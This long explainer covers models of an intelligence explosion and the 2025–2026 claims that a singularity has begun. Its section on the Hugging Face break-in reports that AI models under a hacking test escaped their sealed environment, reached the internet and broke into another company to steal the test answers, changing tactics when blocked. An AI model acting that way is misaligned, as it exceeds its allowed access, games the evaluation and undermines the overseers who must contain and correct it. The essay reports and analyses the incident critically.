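| 50% | 2 | 6 |
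| 90% | 10 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | About 134,000 |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With σ at 0 and 90 per cent of tasks automated, all the staff move to the remaining tenth of the work and do it ten times as fast. A higher σ also lets them rely more on what machines do well. An essential human task does limit research output, but in the right-hand column research might become hundreds of times faster before it reaches that limit. Critics who cite the Baumol effect therefore need to say how many tasks will remain and how essential they are.

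### Solomonoff's shrinking generations

Machines that build better machines improve in steps, whereas economists' models usually treat growth as smooth. In Solomonoff's 1985 example of a speed explosion, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about 34 hours, the twentieth takes two minutes, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

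The example assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. But by Thorstad's figures, chip research became 18 times less productive from 1971 to 2014. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took roughly 14 per cent more research than the last. If that continued, a machine twice as fast would need 57 per cent as long for the next doubling, rather than 50 per cent. Infinitely many doublings would then take about four years and eight months in total.

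Rising research difficulty alone therefore barely delays Solomonoff's singularity. It would prevent the singularity only if each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the one before. Thorstad raised a more serious obstacle, which is that manufacturing wouldn't speed up along with design.

A singularity doesn't require speed to double with each generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that one would still occur if the tenth generation were 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast. If the first generation took two years, all the generations together would take about three years and four months. But if the tenth generation were only 10 times as fast and the hundredth only 100 times, there would be no singularity, because the total time would be infinite.

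### The singularity theorem

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord turned this pattern into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive generations take, and let the gains be the amounts by which each one improves some measure of AI ability. The measure reaches infinity at a definite date if, and only if:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
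- the gains add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. Unless infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, the total gain by that date is finite. If the gains from all the generations add up to a finite total, such as 50, the measure can never rise by more than that.

Both conditions must hold. Suppose that an AI system squares its score every month, starting from 2. The score rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, and after a year it has 1,234 digits. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the score never becomes infinite because each squaring still takes a month.

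In one of Ord's examples, the first generation takes a month and the nth takes 1/n^1.01 months, so the times shrink slightly faster than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month. The gains also shrink, from 1 point to 1/2 to 1/3. The times shrink just fast enough for the score to become infinite after about eight years. For a long time the score hardly seems to rise. After 19 months and a billion generations, the machine has gained only 21 points.

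These cases show that the philosophers argued mostly about the less demanding condition. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is about gains, is stronger than a singularity requires, since even shrinking gains can be enough. But it doesn't specify how long each generation takes, and even the largest gains can't produce a singularity unless each generation is shorter than the last.

In practice, the time each generation takes can't shrink to zero. Designing the next kind of chip-making machine takes decades, and training a large AI model takes months. A system can rewrite the software around an AI model within seconds, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

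Suppose each generation is 50 per cent better than the last. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time, down to a minimum of two months. Without the minimum, ability would become infinite after five years. With it, ability after five years is about 195 times the starting level and is growing only exponentially, elevenfold a year.

Ord thinks a path like this is quite plausible: progress starts at the speed of human research, accelerates while machines shorten each generation, continues at a fast but constant rate, and levels off as ability approaches some limit. Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase. An observer in that phase couldn't tell from the growth rates alone whether a singularity was coming, because that depends on how far the generation time can fall. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their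 generation times.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a fixed set of tasks until it makes none, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100 per cent.

### Lasting acceleration and a temporary burst

Tadepalli asks what it would take for AI research to keep speeding up without more computers or human researchers, a scenario he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. His model separates two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

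Most earlier models combined the two, which implied that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The growth rate of AI technology in his model is

g = δR^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology and R is research output. The constant β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and δ sets the overall pace. If research output rises in proportion to A^m, the growth rate changes in proportion to A^(λm − β). It keeps rising only if λm is greater than β, which means that research output has to grow fast enough to outrun the increasing difficulty.

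In the long run, m is set by whichever kind of progress is slower. This gives two conditions:

efficiency return = λη/β > 1

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

A 1 per cent rise in technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. A return of 1 means that doubling all research done so far doubles efficiency, or doubles the maximum research that those human tasks allow.

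If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks left to humans eventually limit growth. If only capability improves fast enough, the same computers are spread over more tasks, with no increase in total machine labour.

A burst of progress can still occur when one condition for runaway growth is not met. In the example below, AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks and can never do the rest. AI labour rises with the square of the technology level, new ideas get harder to find in proportion to that level, σ is 0.5 and λ is 1. Labour and output are given as multiples of what the human staff supply.

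| Technology level | AI labour | Research output | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 900 | 92 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.05 |

The rate of progress nearly triples while technology improves tenfold, and anyone measuring it then might well conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun. Progress later slows to well below its original rate, because research output approaches its ceiling of 100 while ideas keep getting harder to find.

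Tadepalli's conditions can be met even if the share of tasks done by humans never reaches zero, as long as it shrinks quickly enough. Researchers can check this before automation is complete.

### Estimates of the returns

Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The computing power needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale the rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

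The figure of 2.5 pools four estimates that disagree widely. The table shows the return that each would imply by itself.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for AI that reaches a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
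| Computing power needed to recognise images | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

The result in the last row most weakens the case for an explosion. In that study, researchers retrained older models with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over 11 years, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. If most inventions help only when companies also use far more computing power, software alone may not sustain much acceleration.

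The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46 per cent of that growth to software. He used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above 1.

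That number depends on METR's tasks being similar to AI research. Ord warns that a system could have an infinite time horizon on tasks like these and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Research may depend most on tasks that nobody has managed to turn into a test.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

| Quantity | Main estimate | 95 per cent range | Share of trials above 1 |
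|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, because efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of trials. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of trials with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

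Other researchers have estimated similar returns. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess (Erdil and colleagues), 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) and 1.26 (Ho and Whitfill) for image recognition, and 1.89 for language models (Ho and Whitfill). Most of the ranges around these figures include 1.

The next table shows what such numbers would mean if AI did all the research, the first doubling of efficiency took nine months, and twice as much AI labour did twice as much useful work.

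| Return | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Date at which the formula gives infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 15 years | None |
| 1.00 | The same | 7½ years | None |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 6 years | 17 years |
| 1.89 | 28% shorter | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |

The formula has a singularity only if the return exceeds 1, but whether the return is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference to the first thousandfold gain. A return of 1.89 would make a large difference. The infinities in the last column also depend on smooth growth, so by Ord's theorem a minimum generation time would remove them even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

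Physical limits could slow progress sooner. Tadepalli's model counts only the computers that run AI researchers, not those the researchers would need for experiments. He calls computing for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Other omissions could mean that progress would be faster than the model predicts. It treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, and it doesn't cover the case where people have no research tasks left.

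## Claims that the singularity has begun, 2025–2026

While economists were looking for early signs of a singularity in growth statistics, the heads of several AI companies announced that one had already begun. The table lists their main statements, along with one dismissal. Most of the 2026 dates come from Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, and the date of Musk's first post comes from the blogger Pa Rock (2026).

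| Date | Speaker | Statement | Sense of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Superhuman, gradual and not yet complete |
| 4 January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "We have entered the Singularity" | Superhuman, with no way back |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | Superhuman, still ahead |
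| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Superhuman "at many things" |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Superhuman, but undefined |
| By late July 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Such talk is "made up" | Rejects the idea as speculation |

### Altman's essay and his later remark

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) makes a narrower claim than its first line suggests. Altman wrote that people were "close to building digital superintelligence". He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and added that this wasn't the same as an AI system updating its own code autonomously. Altman never defined the event horizon, but Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

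His remark on the *Relentless* podcast a year later, "This is the moment," had none of these qualifications. But The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that in the same interview he said there had been no single tipping point, and that "the curve can go one way or another". That is hard to reconcile with having passed an event horizon, if the horizon is a point of no return. Perhaps he meant that superintelligence is now certain to arrive but people can still decide who controls it.

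Altman described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same observation but draws the opposite conclusion. Seth argues that an exponential curve looks this way from every point, so how it looks from today is no evidence that today is special, and that people could recognise a singularity only in hindsight. He is right about the curve, for the same reason that Kurzweil's curves have no knee. If progress is as smooth as Altman says, the curve can't show that July 2026 was "the moment".

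In an earlier post, from February 2025, Altman proposed that the intelligence of an AI model is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This is close to Vinge's half-joking rule for software, under which exponential growth in resources brings only steady progress. Altman still expected acceleration, because he thought each fixed gain in intelligence would be worth far more than the last. The singularity he describes should therefore eventually show up in economic statistics, even if intelligence tests show no jump.

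In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected mainly to the word "gentle". He thought Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be. Their dispute is about how dangerous superintelligence would be, so Altman could be right about the timing even if Mowshowitz's objection is correct.

### Musk, Hassabis and Huang

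Musk's post of 4 January did not define the singularity. According to LaPresse (2026), he said on a podcast a few days later that it was the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. On 31 January he described a social network for AI agents as "just the very early stages of the singularity", and Fortune (2026) quotes him as adding that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. People actually use about one part in 20 trillion, so by that measure almost all of the change is still to come.

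Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that by the end of July Musk was saying AI was "already superhuman at many things". This is true, but it sets a low bar, since computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s and at chess since the 1990s.

Hassabis put the singularity in the future and called current AI agents a dress rehearsal. He also predicted that AI might be 100 times as transformative as the industrial revolution, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea”*. There is no accepted way to measure that. Marcus considered "foothills" a safer word than the ones Altman and Musk had used. It is harder to refute because it doesn't specify how far away the singularity is.

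Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had effectively already arrived. The Week reports that by late July he was dismissing talk of a singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". The two views are consistent if he thinks human-level machines won't rapidly improve themselves. Max More took a similar position in 1998, when he expected a surge but no singularity.

All four men led companies that benefit when investors expect a lot from AI. Musk's January podcast coincided with a $20 billion funding round for xAI, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman gave his interview. These incentives are a good reason to want better evidence than their word, but they don't make the claims false. Huang had a similar incentive but dismissed the idea.

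The gradual version of the claim is also hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the change begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

### What researchers replied

Most of the researchers who commented disagreed with Altman. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked whether the singularity had arrived, replied, "No, and nor does Altman," according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). Russell cited Altman's statement in June 2026 that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Altman seems inconsistent if by "singularity" he meant AI that builds better AI. But his forecast could have been too cautious, so it is weak evidence about how much research AI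 was already doing.

Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made a similar argument in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). A company fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses it. A model that broke into another company's computers in July was therefore the same afterwards as before. AI systems help improve AI, for example by writing code and generating training data, but Riemer and Peter stressed that people start every training run and engineering project.

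Their description of fixed weights is accurate, but it matters less than they suggest. Good's argument requires machines that can design better successors. A machine could do this without changing itself, just as engineers design computers without redesigning their own brains. A new model can also learn from what people recorded about the last one. Bostrom's recruit can therefore pass on some experience through training, though not the detailed knowledge of a workplace that an employee gains over several years.

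Their point about who starts the work is stronger, but "human-initiated" covers both someone who directs every experiment and someone who types one sentence and comes back a month later to find a better model. Whether a runaway occurs depends on how much of the work in between requires people.

Riemer and Peter also argued that it makes no sense to ask whether AI has surpassed human intelligence, because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. This is a good objection to claims that AI has surpassed people in general. It is less of a problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which, as Chalmers pointed out, needs only one ability that improves itself, such as skill at AI research.

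Marcus argued that AI met none of the possible definitions of the singularity. It hadn't brought an age of abundance, people hadn't merged with machines, and forecasters could still see ahead. Employers who had boasted of replacing workers with AI were hiring people again. To judge whether AI was as good as the best people, he used ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count, AI could do at most two.

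A few people did agree with Altman, for different reasons. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, thought AI might have reached the singularity because it could solve mathematical problems that people couldn't, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026). The investor Steven Boykey Sidley expected AI to design its own next version with human oversight "only at the edges", and thought this process had already begun. The author James Barrat said that AI had "slipped from our control".

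### The break-in at Hugging Face

Barrat was referring to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days before Altman's remark. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped a sealed computer environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to Shivam, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days, and the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

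Brian Jackson, an analyst at a technology research firm, replied that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, whereas here people had set the goal and OpenAI could still shut the models down. His description of the incident is fair. But neither Good nor Vinge required a machine to choose its own goals, and a machine can escape human control while pursuing exactly the goal people gave it.

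The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed OpenAI for not isolating the test properly and dismissed the attack as "script kiddie automation", meaning the work of amateurs running other people's tools. He is probably right about the isolation, but OpenAI says the models found a previously unknown software flaw, which goes beyond running other people's tools.

Marcus argued that people "can still perfectly well shut this stuff off" if they want to. That remains true, but OpenAI took days to identify its own agent as the intruder, and people can't shut off something they don't know is running. The incident shows that people had less control than they thought, but it isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the models didn't build or improve any other model.

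### If nothing marks the crossing

Bostrom also compared the singularity to crossing a black hole's event horizon without noticing. If he is right, life would look equally normal whether or not people had crossed it. Critics therefore can't refute Altman by pointing out that life looks normal, but the comparison doesn't support his claim either. Someone who put the chance of a crossing at 10 per cent should not change that estimate because life looks normal.

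Evidence is still possible. A traveller who knows a black hole's mass can use a well-tested theory to calculate where its horizon is. It is about 3 kilometres from the centre for a black hole as heavy as the Sun, and about 12 million kilometres for the one in the middle of our galaxy. AI forecasters have formal conditions for runaway growth, but they can't yet measure the important quantities well enough to know whether those conditions have been met.

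Even the traveller's calculation can be wrong, because the position of an event horizon depends on what falls in later. If an enormous shell of matter were collapsing around her, she could already be inside a horizon while the space near her was still empty. A society's point of no return might also depend on later events. Whether it was too late in July 2026 to prevent some outcome may depend on what governments and companies do in 2027.

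A more practical approach is to ask what people can supposedly no longer do and check whether they can do it. A successful international pause would refute the claim that nobody can stop AI development, and repeated failures to slow down would support it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development in case they were needed. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

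Gao and Marcus can both be right, since people could be able to stop AI development but unwilling to do so. AI development clearly hasn't met Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, under which a change is irreversible only if nobody could undo it, however much they wanted to. It comes closer to meeting a looser standard that also counts unwillingness, but nobody has seriously tried to stop it, so it is unclear how much resistance an attempt would face.

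### AI research done by AI

It is easier to check whether AI is building better AI. Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman disagreed about whether the singularity had begun, but both accepted this recursive self-improvement as the test.

AI systems already do a lot of this work. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that its coding model Codex was speeding up the research used to improve it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year when use of coding agents rose sharply among OpenAI's researchers. At Anthropic, Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adds to its products. In one internal test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made training code run about 52 times as fast, compared with about four times for a skilled person.

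Writing code is only part of research, and critics could reasonably say that people still came up with the ideas. Anthropic tested whether its agents could do more by giving them an open-ended safety problem. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that its models were still much worse at choosing their own goals.

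A broader measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Shivam reports that it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is seven to eight doublings in about two years, or one about every three months. Tadepalli's figure was one every 131 days since 2023, but the difference could come from the choice of start and end dates, so it is weak evidence that the doubling time is shrinking. The horizon measures performance on tasks that people have set, so it doesn't show whether AI systems can decide which questions are worth asking.

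The intervals between new models shrank, at least for a while. Shivam notes that Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next two leading models followed at intervals of 186 and 73 days. If the intervals had kept shrinking at that rate, the next two would have been about 30 and 12 days. Instead, the average interval in 2026 was roughly 60 days as of July. Release dates are also a poor measure of progress, because companies choose when to release a model and what to call it.

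In August Axios reported that people at the leading companies still chose research goals, checked results and ran the enormous computing centres that training requires. Some new companies aim to automate more of this work. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving Google to start one of them, Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI.

### Superhuman ability

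The strongest evidence for superhuman ability comes from mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least ten years. An internal version of its Astra model produced the results, which range from group theory to lattice cryptography, and the proof checker Lean confirmed them, according to TechCentral.

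Altman had proposed his own test in September 2025. He said that in "another couple of years" AI might make scientific discoveries that people can't make on their own, and that this would begin to feel like superintelligence, according to Fortune (2025). AI has arguably passed this test a year early. No one can prove that people couldn't have solved these problems eventually, but they had failed to for at least ten years.

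The August results strengthen the case that Romano made a few days earlier. If any result is of Nobel calibre, it may also raise Marcus's count of two tasks out of ten. Marcus is still right that Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass the best people at every intellectual activity, which no AI system does.

Riemer and Peter's statement in July that AI was "hopeless" at some tasks that any child can do is now too strong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had previously got wrong. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. But the average fell to 86 per cent when models had to answer correctly every time, including on slightly altered versions of the question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

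So the best models can do some simple things, but not reliably. A system that solves decades-old mathematical problems and sometimes miscounts the objects in a picture fits Riemer and Peter's view that abilities can't be ranked on a single scale. It also shows why calling a system "superhuman at many things" is very different from calling it "superhuman".

### Output and productivity

The economy shows nothing comparable. At its early-2026 growth rate of 2.9 per cent a year, American output per hour would take about 24 years to double. Stanford's trackers of growth and productivity were still neutral in July. Growth is far below the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus counted as a singularity.

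This is consistent with the evidence about research. Altman wrote in 2025 that some scientists were already two or three times as productive as before AI. If scientists produced 1 per cent of a country's output and all became three times as productive, total output would rise only once, by 2 per cent. Their discoveries might be worth far more later, but companies would first have to turn them into products.

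Evidence about jobs is mixed. Marcus pointed to employers who were rehiring, while Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот“* describes thousands of recent job cuts because of AI. Both can happen if AI replaces some workers but disappoints some employers who tried it. The rehiring counts against the view that AI can do most jobs, but it doesn't show whether AI is superhuman at mathematics, since very few people work as mathematicians.

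### How well forecasts have worked

If a prediction horizon had arrived, recent forecasts about AI should have failed badly. The table compares several forecasts from 2024 and 2025 with what happened. The survey in the first row, which Vesti.bg also mentions, covered 2,778 AI specialists. Electrek (2026) reports Musk's forecast, and the next comes from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

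| Forecast | Published | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds that AI beats people at every task by 2047 | January 2024 | Open |
| AGI by 2025 (Musk) | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, perhaps as early as 2026 (Amodei) | October 2024 | Arguably right for mathematics, doubtful for most other fields |
| The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year (Altman) | February 2025 | Nearly right |
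| AI systems that find new insights, probably in 2026 (Altman) | June 2025 | Right |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world, perhaps in 2027 (Altman) | June 2025 | Open |
| Discoveries people can't make alone, plausible within a couple of years (Altman) | September 2025 | Arguably right, about a year early |

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The robot forecast is too vague to score fairly, because robots have done tasks in factories since the 1960s. The Indian Express reported that Altman had predicted such robots would be commonplace by 2027, which would be much easier to refute, but he wrote only that 2027 "may see the arrival" of them.

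Musk was too optimistic, but several of the other forecasters were close, which would have been impossible if the future had become unforeseeable. However, these are well-known forecasts by a few people, and most were for only one or two years ahead. A proper test would score many forecasts and compare them with similar ones from earlier decades.

Forecasters were also better at predicting that AI would make discoveries than at predicting what they would be. Altman, for example, expected new insights in 2026 but didn't predict that one would be a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This is like the weak chess player's position against a strong program. The loss of foresight is real but limited, and scientists have never been able to foresee much of what their colleagues would discover.

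### The evidence in December 2026

The table has separate rows for the two parts of the superhuman sense, level and self-improvement, because AI could surpass people without designing its own successors. The prediction horizon and the point of no return also have their own rows.

| Sense | Observable sign | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI changes how people live or work in ways few foresaw | Present in programming and mathematics, and spreading |
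| Growth | World output doubles much faster than every 20 years | Absent |
| Superhuman: level | Machines surpass the best people at nearly every intellectual task | Absent overall, but present in parts of mathematics |
| Superhuman: self-improvement | AI designs better successors with little human help, and each takes less time | Partly present: AI does much of the work, but people set the goals |
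| Prediction horizon | Forecasts about AI fail much more often than they used to | No sign over one or two years; longer periods untested |
| Point of no return | Determined efforts to stop or reverse the change fail | Untested |

Altman and Musk are right only if they mean the modest sense, or if they count as the singularity a process that has started but may not run away. Such a process could still stall, as Vinge thought it might if software proved too hard. In the self-improvement row, the measures to watch are how long each new generation of AI takes to develop and how much of the work people still do. If both kept falling, the case for a runaway would be much stronger than anything Altman or Musk could cite in July.
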